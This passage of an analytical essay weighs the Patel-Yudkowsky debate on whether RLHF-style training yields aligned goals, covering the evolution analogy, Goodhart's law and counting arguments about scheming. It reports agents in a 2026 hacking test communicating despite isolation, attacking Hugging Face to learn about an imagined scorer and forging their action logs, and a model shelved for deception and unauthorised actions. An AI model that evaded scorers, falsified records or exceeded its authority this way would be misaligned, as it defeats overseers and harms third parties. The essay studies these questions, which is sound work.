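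The same experiments include an early case of what worried Yudkowsky. The researchers used 60,000 comparisons to train GPT-2 to summarise articles, and it became what they call a "smart copier", which mostly copied whole sentences from the article and skipped irrelevant openings. Raters preferred these summaries to the reference summaries that people had written. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some raters were checking for copied sentences as a quick test of accuracy, in which case the model had learned to pass that test. They warned that high ratings from the same people who supplied the training data would not show that the ratings measured what anyone cared about.

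A copied sentence is harmless and may even help keep a summary accurate. But even a model that could barely summarise showed a gap between what the raters rewarded and what the researchers wanted. By "worked", Patel meant that the method could still make each new model more useful and better behaved. Yudkowsky meant that it should stop the model from going wrong in ways its makers hadn't foreseen, and by that standard OpenAI and Microsoft had done badly the previous winter.

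Patel thinks the failures teach us something, and he asks Yudkowsky to concede that a world where weaker, flawed models come first is safer than one without them (0:48:12). Yudkowsky answers that the chess program Stockfish and the Go program AlphaGo didn't fail in interesting ways when people scaled them up, so a better method than this one probably exists (0:48:33). He admits that neither program was heading for general intelligence. The comparison is also weak because the rules of Go determine who has won, so AlphaGo had no human rater to please.

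Patel then brings up the Apollo programme, in which engineers learned from early disasters (0:49:04). Yudkowsky replies by moving one hand slowly to show how fast people learn from their failures, and the other quickly to show how fast AI systems gain ability (0:49:23). This is his best reply in the exchange, because learning from GPT-3's mistakes helps only if people do it before the next model makes its own. But the reply depends on how the two speeds compare, and neither man gives a measurement of either on the podcast.

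### The agents that wanted to fool the scorer

By 2026 companies were testing *agents*, models that work on a computer for hours or days without help. In July, OpenAI ran a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a target program through a particular flaw and bring back a piece of data, called the flag, as proof. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible.

According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, sent two staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research into OpenAI to study the records.

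The agents had soon found a way to produce any flag without doing the task. They held back from using it because they wrongly believed an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained that way. Much of what they did next was research into that imagined scorer. They hoped Hugging Face's servers would hold clues about how it worked. They also built a tool that made the record show one command while another ran. METR found traces of its use in about 7% of the records it examined, all of them small tests.

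METR found that the agents recognised the attack as outside their task and unethical. They joined in because they thought the cheating research would be useful to the group and because they were inclined to help their peers. This counts against Patel's view that a model will become what its trainers reward. The agents had learned what people would disapprove of, and could say so, but they took part anyway. Any good conduct they showed depended heavily on what they thought somebody would check.

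The motives were less alien than Yudkowsky's theory implies, though. After recruiters pressured them, some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run an experiment for the others. People make similar sacrifices in wars and strikes. Patel had hoped that human-like motives would make a system safer, but here loyalty to the group made a large attack possible.

The incident supports Yudkowsky's more general expectation that a capable system under pressure to score well will study the scorer. It was not a test of RLHF itself, because the agents were trying to satisfy an automated scorer and METR's investigation did not cover how training had produced their behaviour.

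### A shelved model and a reassuring rating

Two months later OpenAI held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of its conduct. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reported that it had shown more deceptive behaviour in internal tests than its predecessor. In some tests it didn't accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond what users had authorised without asking. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* mentions two safety evaluations on which the model did worse but names neither, so outsiders can't judge how large the decline was.

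Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the new model was less "lazy", meaning less inclined to give up when a task got hard, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised action. The formula for RLHF makes the trade-off easy to understand. If training rewards finished work, it also rewards exceeding permissions to finish it, unless the score penalises that enough. The reports don't say whether this happened in Astra.

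Both speakers could cite the episode as evidence for their view. A newer OpenAI model was worse on honesty than the one before, so we can't assume the steady carry-over that Patel described at 0:46:32. But OpenAI's tests caught the problem, and the company gave up a planned launch because of it. That is close to the learning from failure that Patel meant when he brought up Apollo.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which came out on 24 July, is much more reassuring. Anthropic reports no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5, and it had judged Claude Fable 5, an earlier and generally more capable model, to pose "very low alignment risk". In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi quotes the qualification that the risk is very low but higher than for models Anthropic released before Mythos Preview.

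This is a company's assessment of its own model, based on tests that the model might recognise as tests. Even if it is correct, it is evidence for Patel's side mainly against anyone who thought that models this capable would already be uncontrollable, and much weaker evidence against Yudkowsky, whose prediction is about systems smarter than their makers. A model's risk also depends on its abilities, so a model rated low-risk could still have motives that nobody would want in a more capable one.

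### Yudkowsky's own hopeful version

Yudkowsky makes the interview's most detailed case for RLHF. At 2:42:43 Patel suggests that alignment may be easy, since civilisation has put so little effort into it. Yudkowsky answers with a long speech about how he might be wrong (2:43:24). His sentences run together, but he does outline a plan.

Yudkowsky thinks making a model nice would require cautious people in charge who know what to aim for. They would look for the niceness in humans and try to bring it out in the AI. He would not use ordinary paid raters, because they had produced what he calls a "strange telephone announcement creature" that talks like a corporation. He would train the model on kind and sensible people, real and fictional. His examples are the blogger Scott Alexander and *So You Want to Be a Wizard*, a children's fantasy novel. Separately, he would train it to tell valid arguments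 from invalid ones. That is harder, but he thinks he could find a dozen people able to supply the data.

Once the model can recognise text that is nice, valid, kind and careful, the engineers could use it to filter the training data and then train on what remains, "the light that's in humanity". He hopes this would avoid the *Waluigi problem*, the fear that a model taught to play a good character also learns to become that character's evil opposite.

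All this still yields only a nice mask. He then borrows a saying he half disagrees with, that consciousness is when the mask eats the shoggoth. He imagines training the system to reflect on itself until the character it presents has some control over the machinery that produces that character, so that being nice becomes "more what the system is, less what it's pretending to be". Such a system might see that making it much smarter, or building a successor, could destroy its niceness. It wouldn't want to lose that niceness, so it would help its makers protect it. Its makers must also keep it from becoming too capable, because a very smart model would kill them after pretraining, before RLHF had begun. If all goes well, they end up with "a genuine ally".

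In a later coin-flip experiment by Marks and colleagues, the Assistant's preferences influenced the model's predictions of a user's words, which might be a faint sign that a mask can influence what lies behind it. Vetter and colleagues could not reliably corrupt models by fine-tuning them on human-written stories about villains, so the filtering may matter less than he thought. But adding such stories at the end of training is a different test from leaving them out at the start, so this is only weak evidence. Later research supports his remark about raters most strongly, because in the experiments on sycophancy and manipulation, the damage always came from what the people giving feedback happened to like.

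Patel says the plan sounds compelling and he doesn't see why it doesn't rise to even 1% (2:49:06). Yudkowsky says this was his alignment fantasy in 2003, that current researchers haven't got as far as he had then, and that they can now copy his answers from the podcast and call them obvious (2:49:14). When Patel asks about money, Yudkowsky says he knows people with a billion dollars and has no idea how to turn it into good alignment research (2:50:45). Patel deserved a better answer, because most of this one is about the people doing the work and leaves open whether the plan would succeed if better researchers tried it.

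One can reconstruct a low probability of success for Yudkowsky from four things the plan needs: careful people, good data, a character that really takes control, and a model that isn't dangerous too early. If each had an even chance and they were independent, all four would come true about 6% of the time. To get below 1%, each would need a chance of around 30%. Chances that low aren't absurd, but Yudkowsky never gives such figures, and the conditions aren't independent. Careful people are more likely to choose good data and to stop before the model becomes dangerous, so success is likelier than the simple product suggests.

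His argument therefore depends heavily on his doubts about the people in charge, whom he calls "disaster monkeys." He says the current ones will not try his plan. OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is some evidence that a leading company will give up a launch when a model's conduct is bad enough. Rebuilding the training data around the kindest people one can find would be a much bigger step.

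## What does human evolution show about the goals that training produces?

Even careful trainers can only reward what a system does, and Yudkowsky thinks human evolution, the one great precedent for shaping minds this way, turned out badly. Natural selection keeps the genes that spread best, and biologists call success at spreading them *inclusive genetic fitness*. It is "inclusive" because it counts help to relatives, who carry many of the same genes, as well as a person's own children. Yudkowsky calls fitness "the sole loss function on which humans were optimized" (0:24:46), but hardly any human wants it for its own sake.

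His argument comes in two parts of the interview, more than two hours apart:

1. Selection judged our ancestors only by how well their genes spread.
2. It didn't give them a wish to spread genes. It gave them separate wants, such as sweet and fatty food, sex, status and children, which promoted fitness in the conditions of the time.
3. As people became cleverer they made new options, such as ice cream, condoms and pornography, which satisfy these wants without helping their genes.
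4. Training an AI also keeps whatever scores well. It will therefore probably produce a jumble of wants that went with good scores in training, and a much more capable system will satisfy them in ways its makers would hate.

Yudkowsky had asked long before, in *Thou Art Godshatter*, why a process that selects for nothing but fitness would build brains that invent condoms.

Patel thinks people have not moved that far from what evolution selected for. Most still want children and look after their kin (0:25:03). People keep having children even though modern life is already *out of distribution*, meaning unlike the circumstances humans evolved in. Patel therefore calls human evolution, the one case we can observe, "evidence for hope" (0:30:46).

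### Do people want children or genes?

Yudkowsky imagines offering parents the chance to have all the DNA in their children replaced with a sturdier material and the information on it rewritten (0:25:28). The children would still resemble their parents, but they would be healthier, a bit smarter and more cheerful. Yudkowsky thinks many parents would accept, especially if they were very intelligent or their friends had already done it. Patel expects most people to refuse (0:27:30), though he would accept himself (0:30:23).

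Anyone tempted by the offer can see that what they want for their children doesn't depend on copying their own DNA. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's later co-author, makes the same point in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* by asking whether parents would protest if their children moved to silicon. But the example assumes its conclusion if it is used to forecast what humanity will do, because nobody has made the offer and Patel disputes how people would respond.

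Patel also comes close to a better objection by suggesting that copying a gene into another material still counts as copying it (0:27:16), but he drops the point when Yudkowsky says the information would change too. The essay *The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that selection works on heritable traits, whatever molecule carries them. If the altered children resemble their parents and can pass the resemblance on, the parents have kept much of what selection favours. How much they lose depends on how thorough the rewrite is, which Yudkowsky leaves vague.

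Yudkowsky's gallon jar is a worse example. He says Patel could fill it with his own DNA using PCR, a laboratory method for copying DNA, and calls him "misaligned" because he doesn't (0:30:10). But a jar of DNA has no descendants, so selection has never favoured filling one. Animals could carry spare copies of their genome in every cell with almost no disadvantage, as *The Evolution Argument Sucks* points out, yet they generally don't.

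Sperm banks are a much better example of Yudkowsky's point, and Patel had already mentioned them (0:25:03). Yudkowsky and Soares use them in *A lot of people want kids*, on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies site. The banks pay donors, whereas men who wanted fitness above all would pay to donate. Most tyrants never tried to father thousands of children, and birth rates are falling. This is the present-day evidence Patel asked for, and it shows people pursue fitness far less than they could.

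Human wants still partly match genetic fitness, even after farming, cities and cheap contraception. The evidence is that there are about eight billion people (Patel says ten billion). Contraception also gives a reproductive advantage to people who want children for their own sake, so selection may slowly strengthen that desire.

Patel then says that, without knowing how people would respond to the DNA offer, we should go by the world as it is today (0:35:43). Yudkowsky replies that on this principle the calendar will never show 2024, because it never has (0:35:55). He is right that the principle fails. Nobody has made the offer, so people would be having children in 2023 whether they are deeply attached to their genes or would abandon DNA at the first good offer. We therefore can't tell from the births which is true.

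But the calendar doesn't support Yudkowsky's forecast either. We expect a new year because we know how calendars work, and nobody understands parents that well, as Patel points out (0:36:24). Yudkowsky gives a better reason a minute later: parents already make some effort to have healthier children (0:37:22). Parents do have that motive, but we don't know how they would weigh health against strangeness.

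### The carpentry test

Later Patel asks how anyone can reason about intelligent beings if the whole history of the only ones we know doesn't count as evidence (3:09:27). Yudkowsky replies that we should look at why people's choices changed. He appeals to *Goodhart's law*, which holds that a measure stops being a good guide once people aim at it.

His example is a carpentry test (3:11:36). If people who have never been to school take it, the highest scorers will be the ones who can do carpentry. If someone then offers money for high scores, people will study the test itself and end up with higher scores than the carpenters but less skill.

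Suppose an hour of woodwork adds one point to a person's test score and an hour of memorising old test papers adds three. While nobody memorises the papers, a carpenter with 50 hours of practice scores 50 points more than a beginner. Once people can earn money from a high score, a beginner can overtake him with 17 hours of memorising, without learning any woodwork.

Sweetness and fat were good signs of nourishment among the foods our ancestors could find. People later searched deliberately for whatever tasted best and found ice cream. Yudkowsky stresses the role of this search. People's wants didn't change, but cleverer people found options that satisfied those wants better and served fitness less well. If the same is true of an AI system, its good behaviour while it has few options is weak evidence of how it will behave when it has many.

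Goodhart's law gives no measure of how bad the damage will be, however. An examiner can limit it by rewriting the test, and people have other desires that can limit it too. The 2025 book uses sucralose, a sweetener with almost no calories, as an example of people satisfying an evolved taste while defeating its purpose. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* replies that in a rich country sugar makes people obese and less fertile, so sucralose moves them back towards fitness. People also want to be healthy, and that desire partly corrected the damage done by their desire for sugar. It is an open question whether an AI system's wants would correct one another in the same way.

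### Which spruce trees?

Patel asks what someone watching the first humans would have predicted for the spruce tree, which still exists even though humans became intelligent (3:04:49). He suggests that people might be to AI what spruces are to people (3:14:48). Yudkowsky objects that spruces have a long-term future only because some humans happen to want them, and that picking them as the example after the fact is like "firing an arrow and then drawing a circle around the target" (3:06:15).

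Patel objects that they are arguing about the future, so Yudkowsky can't use his own prediction of it as evidence (3:07:18). The objection is fair, but Patel soon does the same by claiming that spruces will still exist millions of years from now, even if humans become much smarter (3:14:20).

The exchange improves when Yudkowsky asks which spruces Patel means (3:15:09). People of the far future might keep ordinary spruces, diseases included, or replace them with sparkling giant ones that have rockets. An AI with some reason to keep humans might likewise keep severed heads in jars, or people who relive the same day forever. Patel had started from the outcome he wanted and looked for a motive that would lead to it. But a system with that motive would look for the best way to satisfy it, which might be something Patel never thought of. This argument doesn't depend on a disputed forecast, and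 Patel grants that it is the better one (3:19:09).

This argument works well against motives that involve people only incidentally, such as wanting data or liking old things. Affection is harder to dismiss this way, because being fond of someone includes wanting things to go well by his own standards. The spruces are also still a small piece of evidence for Patel that one species can be far more capable than another and leave it alone for a very long time, at least while it has no better use for the ground.

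### Where does a wish for power come from?

Patel suggests that humans seek power partly because tribal life rewarded it (0:32:37). He says the drive became stronger than general intelligence required, so an AI with a different history might have much less of it (0:33:51). Yudkowsky answers that a system that wants anything will get more of it if it has more power, and that a smart enough system will know this (0:34:13). He calls this a fact about the environment, not about the mind.

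The two claims are compatible because Patel is talking about enjoying power for its own sake and Yudkowsky about using it as a means. *The selfish machine*, an essay on the same question, supports Patel's view on enjoyment and raises the question of why an AI that natural selection hasn't shaped would want to dominate anyone. But Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, expects AI systems to undergo natural selection themselves and so acquire instincts for dominance and self-preservation, according to Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophical paper with nearly the same title as the essay.

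Yudkowsky's argument doesn't depend on Hendrycks being right. The agents that METR investigated in 2026 had no tribal past, though they had learned from a lot of human writing, and they broke into Hugging Face because they hoped to learn how a scorer worked. But the claim that more power is useful is weaker than the claim that the system will try to take over. A modest or short-lived goal needs little power, and an attempt to grab more can fail and be punished. The argument is frightening only if a system has large, lasting goals and a good chance of getting away with a power grab, so Yudkowsky still has to show that training produces such goals.

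### A genome is not a mind

The most detailed attack on the evolution analogy was already in print when Patel and Yudkowsky met. In March 2023 Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of doom at around 5%, published a long reply to Yudkowsky's Bankless interview. He divides any learner, human or machine, into three levels:

| What the level does | In humans | In AI systems |
|---|---|---|
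| Sets up the learning process | Genome | Training code |
| Stores what the learner picks up | Connections between brain cells | The model's billions of numbers |
| Applies it to the situation at hand | Activity of brain cells | Activity the model computes for one input |

Selection changes only the genome. It can make sugar rewarding, but it can't directly adjust what an adult has come to value. Gradient descent directly adjusts the numbers stored in a model. Pope compares shaping values through evolution to landing a plane at a particular airport when you can influence only the shape of the fuselage at take-off. He also stresses that our ancestors couldn't value fitness because they had no concept of it, whereas a language model will have some concept of what people want.

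Pope adds that a child born today develops her tastes in a world that already has ice cream. Comparing ancestral and modern people therefore means comparing two learners with different experience, not one trained system moved to new surroundings, and two learners can be expected to differ more. On Pope's account, people like ice cream because eating it triggers an inborn reward, so AI developers should simply avoid rewarding bad actions. He doesn't claim this is easy, since engineers often use learned rewards whose exact form they don't know.

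In Pope's scheme, the genome fixes what a person finds rewarding, and the brain then learns to get it. In RLHF, the reward model plays a similar role to the genome. Ice cream then corresponds to an answer that the reward model overrates, such as flattery. The corrected analogy suggests that the trained system will learn to exploit mistakes in the reward, as Williams and colleagues' manipulative chatbots did. It no longer suggests that the system will want something utterly alien.

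Yudkowsky replied online that Pope's essay was "kinda long" and asked for its strongest point. He was surprised that anyone would answer an unscripted podcast instead of "A List of Lethalities", his written summary of the reasons for pessimism. Pope answered that he had criticised the list's item on evolution seven months earlier, and that this criticism had received much less attention. He offered his objections on self-improving AI and on evolution. Yudkowsky responded to the objection on self-improvement and said Pope had misunderstood him.

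Five days after Patel's interview came out, Pope published a second essay, *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. The "sharp left turn" is the idea that an AI system's abilities will suddenly leap ahead of its alignment, as human abilities once leapt ahead of evolution's control. Pope argues that human abilities leapt because culture let people pass on their knowledge, when for most of evolutionary history nearly everything a brain learned was lost when it died. AI developers, in Pope's account, already put most of their computing power into a single large training run and keep what the model learns, so AI has no similar loss of knowledge to overcome.

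Yudkowsky similarly says at 3:11:36 that culture changes people's options faster than selection can respond. But then slow correction is part of the explanation. Selection needs many generations to react to condoms, whereas a company can retrain a model in weeks. Unless AI abilities also grow faster than trainers can respond, the comparison with evolution makes the problem look worse than it is.

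### The 2025 book and its critics

Yudkowsky and Soares returned to evolution in their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *IABIED Book Review* quotes the book's claim that a superintelligence made with "anything remotely like current techniques" will kill everyone. The fourth chapter, "You Don't Get What You Train For", relies heavily on the example of natural selection.

*Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, also on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies site, grants the difference between genomes and minds but argues that it makes matters worse. Everything natural selection built into humans had to fit into three billion letters of DNA, or about 750 megabytes. Our ancestors needed to look like good friends, and a few genes can't hold complete instructions for faking friendship, so it was simpler to make people who really were friendly. Gradient descent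 can store an enormous number of conversational patterns, so a model could learn to look friendly in every situation it meets without being friendly.

This is a serious argument, but it weakens the evolution analogy. If the two processes differ so much that selection could produce sincere friendship where gradient descent wouldn't, then selection's failure to produce a love of fitness is also weaker evidence about gradient descent. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves advise care with biological analogies. Their argument about storage also needs evidence from actual models. If a model already represents friendly people, reusing that character may be easier than storing a million separate pretences, as the work on personas suggests.

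Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the closest comparison for gradient descent is learning within a human lifetime. They write that someone raised in a culture where everyone thinks lending at interest is immoral will very probably think so too, so "you do get what you train for". They run Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they have a stake in the answer. Their example is also less reassuring than they suppose. Medieval merchants learned just such a rule growing up, but they also learned to get around it with contracts that paid the lender without calling the payment interest.

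Barnett and colleagues have a stronger case when they object that the book offers little evidence from deep learning. They say the misbehaviour it cites, such as blackmail, cheating and flattery, looks human rather than alien. But a person with those traits and vastly greater abilities would still be dangerous.

Defenders of the analogy, such as a character in the dialogue *The Standard Analogy*, reply that evolution is the only process we know of that produced a general intelligence by selecting on results. But childhood has also produced general intelligence, billions of times, through a process that resembles gradient descent more closely than evolution does. We also now have direct evidence of what training produces. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* compares using the analogy to estimating casualties in the war in Ukraine from the average of past wars when reports from the war itself are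 available. It accepts only that selecting for something *can* produce a creature that wants something else.

That modest conclusion is about as much as evolution can support. Direct adjustment provides better evidence for Yudkowsky. In the emergent misalignment experiments, a little training on insecure code made a model broadly malicious, which nobody had asked for. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* remarks that people's characters don't usually change so much after a little practice at one task. The comparison with human learning therefore fails there as well. Direct adjustment allows far more control than selection, but trainers can't yet predict everything it will change. In those experiments, a little more training largely undid the damage, which no trainer could do for a species.

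### Dogs, and somebody watching them

Patel asks what would happen if people bred dogs to be both more intelligent and friendlier (3:19:44). This is closer to AI training than evolution in the wild is, because a breeder decides what to reward. Yudkowsky expects it to work while the dogs are less intelligent than their breeders. He expects trouble once they understand the breeding programme, have opinions about it and can put on an act (3:20:29). If they still had strong preferences about humans, they might invent something that satisfied those preferences better than real humans do, as ice cream does for a taste for fruit and meat (3:22:08).

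*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* illustrates this worry with dogs. Most breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted, which is reassuring, but superintelligent dogs might replace humanity with ideal owners who played with them more. According to the essay, breeders would have time to prevent this by selecting for deeper loyalty as the dogs grew smarter. Paul Christiano had similarly argued in 2022 that breeding humans for friendliness would plausibly keep working far beyond present human ability, provided the smartest humans who were still friendly ran the process carefully.

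Neither speaker can know how the dogs would turn out, and Patel admits that he finds the question very hard to reason about (3:23:44). But Yudkowsky concedes that, given thousands of years and no ethical constraints, he could perhaps breed dogs that stayed genuinely nice. He would provoke the strange behaviour early to study it (3:24:12). He thinks gradient descent would be harder, because dogs start with brains much like ours, and he expects OpenAI to go about it badly (3:25:17). So he thinks selecting on behaviour could work, but that it needs more skill and time than AI companies have.

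This makes the presence of designers the most important difference between evolution and AI training. Natural selection had no foresight, and humans evolved without condoms. The philosopher William MacAskill, criticising the book, points out that developers can try a model in situations chosen to bring out its faults, look inside it, and train against a general desire for power. Patel made a cruder version of this argument when he said that people design AI systems deliberately and step by step (0:32:11). Yudkowsky objected that nobody was being careful yet, but granted the premise for the sake of argument (0:32:27). Patel then compared the designers to a weak god who strikes down any man he sees "pulling out" (0:32:37).

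The book replies that some faults will appear only after a system has thought about its own goals or built a successor, when it may be too late to correct them. Trainers also can't test a system by giving it irreversible power, and a clever system may recognise an imitation of that situation. The agents in OpenAI's hacking test already changed their behaviour based on what they thought a scorer would read. They were clumsy enough to get caught, and OpenAI's own tests later caught GPT-6.1 Astra. We can't use human evolution to estimate how often such checks will fail, because nobody was checking our ancestors' goals as they evolved.

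## How did Yudkowsky get from not knowing the future to near-certain doom?

Yudkowsky says that an alien who had watched 10,000 planets build AI could predict fairly narrowly which goals our training methods will produce (2:29:22). People don't have that evidence, and their own evolution is a poor substitute for it. So Yudkowsky argues from not knowing what an AI will want. When Patel objects to drawing such strong conclusions from hints, Yudkowsky replies that "they're not very strong conclusions" (3:39:35). He thinks Patel is the one making a strong claim, by suggesting that people might survive.

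He never sets the argument out in order, but its premises are scattered through the interview:

1. Almost any goal can go together with high intelligence.
2. Nobody knows which goal training will produce.
3. Someone who doesn't know should spread probability over the possible goals, not over the two outcomes "good" and "bad".
4. For very few of those goals does the best possible world have humans in it.

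So the world that best fulfills the AI's goal will almost certainly have no humans in it. This leads to everyone's death only if the AI is also powerful enough to bring that world about and pursues its goal as fully as it can.

### Aliens who sort pebbles

The first premise is the orthogonality thesis. Patel accepts it, but he reads out an objection from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2:14:30). Aaronson wrote that if you accept a practical version of the thesis, you can't regard education as a means of moral improvement. He objected that education has, on the whole, improved people's goals as well as their ability to reach them.

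Yudkowsky agrees that people like Aaronson get nicer as they get smarter. He answers with an old story about aliens who care about sorting pebbles into correct heaps (2:15:23). The correct heaps are the prime numbers, so the aliens accept heaps of seven and eleven and reject heaps of eight, nine and ten. They used to think 21 might be correct, until somebody laid the pebbles out in three rows of seven. A cleverer alien would also reject 91, which is 7 × 13. Education improves these aliens' judgement about heaps, but no amount of it will make them care about people.

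Yudkowsky adds that humans are more complicated because they have many desires that can conflict. Someone who has to kill to survive may come to feel differently about killing than someone rich enough never to have to. He expects a language model's preferences to shift too, until it knows itself well enough to rewrite itself, at which point they become fixed. Patel asks what a mind needs at the start for its preferences to shift the way Aaronson's did. Yudkowsky says there is no short list, and if there were, it would be the alignment plan (2:19:51).

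The pebble-sorters are a good answer to Aaronson, since they show how learning could improve human goals without leading every possible mind to the same values. But they show only that a mind with different values is possible. Patel asked how likely companies are to build one when they train on human writing, which contains most of the moral arguments that changed people like Aaronson.

### Paperclips, staples and lottery tickets

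Yudkowsky gets from possible to probable through a maximum-entropy distribution (2:25:58), which gives each outcome the same probability if all you know is the list of outcomes. The probabilities therefore depend entirely on the list. His includes futures full of paperclips, staples, tiny spirals, and little machines that output "111" because that text is so predictable.

He uses a lottery to explain which list of possibilities to spread uncertainty over (2:33:30, 3:34:55). Someone who says "either I win or I don't, so it's 50-50" has spread his uncertainty over two outcomes when he should have spread it over the tickets. If there are a million tickets, his chance is one in a million, and he doesn't need a theory of which number will come up to know that. Yudkowsky thinks people make the same mistake when they give AI even odds of turning out well. A listener commenting on *Eliezer on the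 Lunar Society podcast* particularly liked this comparison, which explains how Yudkowsky can be very unsure about the future and still nearly sure of doom.

Patel says he doesn't agree with the analogy (3:33:51) but doesn't say why. He could have said that a lottery has a known number of tickets and that its organisers make each one equally likely to win. But nobody has a list of an AI's possible goals, and companies train models specifically to make some results likelier than others.

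Yudkowsky also changes his list of possibilities. At first he says that someone who claims to be very unsure should consider most arrangements of the solar system's molecules equally probable, and humans exist in hardly any of those. He admits this is only an illustration. When Patel objects, Yudkowsky switches to the different things a computation could maximise (2:27:34). Anyone who reasoned from the first list would also have to expect their kitchen to disappear within hours. A kitchen is a very unusual arrangement of molecules, but ordinary physical processes keep it in place. An outcome can be a tiny fraction of what is possible and still be likely if something tends to produce it.

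Patel more or less makes this point when he says we know the loss function and the training data (2:27:49). Yudkowsky answers that humans came out pretty different from their loss function (2:28:00). That answer relies on the evolution analogy again and has all the same weaknesses.

### How much would human text have to help?

Yudkowsky's "0% instead of 0%", his verdict on a tenfold improvement from human text (0:16:06), is correct arithmetic if the starting chance is small enough. The rule for updating on evidence is:

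new odds = old odds × strength of the evidence

Here the strength of the evidence is how many times more strongly training favours a good goal than a bad one. Suppose one goal in a million is good (an illustrative figure, since Yudkowsky gives none). The odds of a good goal start at 1 to 999,999, and if training favours good goals by a factor of ten, they rise to 10 to 999,999.

| Training favours good goals by a factor of | Chance of a good goal |
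|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 10 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | about 1 in 2 |
| 100,000,000 | about 99 in 100 |

Evidence strong enough to change the odds by a factor of a million is common. Before a friend tells you her seven-digit phone number, any particular number has a one in ten million chance of being hers. Once she tells you, you are nearly certain. Training has overcome much longer odds. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about 10^47 possible strings ten pieces long, and hardly any of them make sense, yet language models write sensible ones almost every time.

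So a tiny starting chance isn't enough for Yudkowsky's argument. He also has to explain why training is so good at selecting what a model writes but so bad at selecting its goals. His explanation is that training scores only outputs. If systems with good and bad goals behave identically in training, their good behaviour has a factor of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged. The factor of ten he offers Patel is a guess between 1 and the phone number, and neither man tries to calculate it.

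Someone can start out more pessimistic than Yudkowsky and still reach a conclusion close to Patel's. In the discussion under *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), a commenter who defends this kind of reasoning puts the chance that a random superintelligent network is friendly at 1 in 10^9999. He then raises it to roughly 20% to account for training on human text, and to perhaps 50% after further training. He says he made the numbers up, but his example shows how little the starting figure can matter.

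### Choosing at random from what?

Philosophers call the rule behind the third premise the *principle of indifference*: if you have no reason to favour any outcome, all outcomes get the same probability. Its main problem is that the probabilities depend on how you divide up the outcomes. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which involves a circle and an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on it. If you draw a random chord (a straight line between two points on the circle), how likely is it to be longer than a side of the triangle?

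- If you pick two random points on the circle and join them, the chance is 1/3.
- If you pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord at right angles to it, the chance is 1/2.
- If you pick a random point inside the circle and make it the chord's midpoint, the chance is 1/4.

All three methods treat something as equally likely, and the question doesn't specify which method to use. "A random goal" has the same problem until somebody specifies how to pick the goal.

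The commenter with the made-up numbers replied that this hardly matters, because friendly goals will be rare under almost any way of dividing things up, unless you build them in. The essay's author called this a counting argument about counting arguments and gave a biological example. Presumably hardly any of the DNA sequences that would produce something as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution keeps producing clever animals with legs. We don't know how hard it is to set up training so that "don't kill us" turns up as reliably as legs do. The author still thinks counting provides some evidence, but less the further the count is from how companies actually train models.

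### The network that shouldn't be able to add

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, had already tested this way of reasoning on a question with a known answer. They were criticizing a report by the researcher Joe Carlsmith on *scheming*, in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can pursue some other goal later. Carlsmith argued that a great many goals could lead a model to scheme, whereas an honest model needs a fairly specific one, so we should assign scheming a substantial probability.

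Belrose and Pope apply the same reasoning to a network that learns to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums. After training on 992 examples, the network could give any answers to the remaining pairs. The number of possible sets of answers has about 430 million digits, and practically all of those sets are wrong. Real networks learn to add, even though this counting argument implies that they should fail on new problems.

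Bad networks exist, but ordinary training somehow doesn't find them. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained networks to get nearly every training example right and do no better than chance on new ones. Many of these lay close to the network that ordinary training found, which scored 98.5% on new examples.

Their defenders already had a good answer, which was to count the settings of a network's numbers instead of the different ways it could behave. Many settings produce the same behaviour, and simple behaviour has far more settings than complicated behaviour. For example, among computer programs exactly 20 bits long, a rule that takes 5 bits to write leaves the other 15 free, so 32,768 programs carry it out. A rule that takes 15 bits leaves only 5 free, so just 32 programs carry it out. Counted this way, the rule for addition has far more settings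 than the rules that match the examples but give wildly wrong answers elsewhere.

This makes the counting argument workable again, but Yudkowsky's third premise requires probability to be spread evenly over goals, and the new version doesn't do that. It favours goals that are simple for a network to represent, and a model trained on human writing already has some idea of what a kind person wants.

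Another reply in the discussion under Belrose and Pope's essay gives Yudkowsky stronger support. Training can weed out a network that adds wrongly, because its mistakes lower its score. A clever schemer would score well whatever it wanted, since its best move is to give the right answers for now. Every goal then fits the training record equally well, so good behaviour isn't evidence about which goal the system has. However, this only applies once a system is clever enough to scheme. A model may have acquired most of its motives before then, while training could still correct them. The commenter himself grants that counting provides negligible evidence about systems for which this kind of scheming isn't a realistic possibility.

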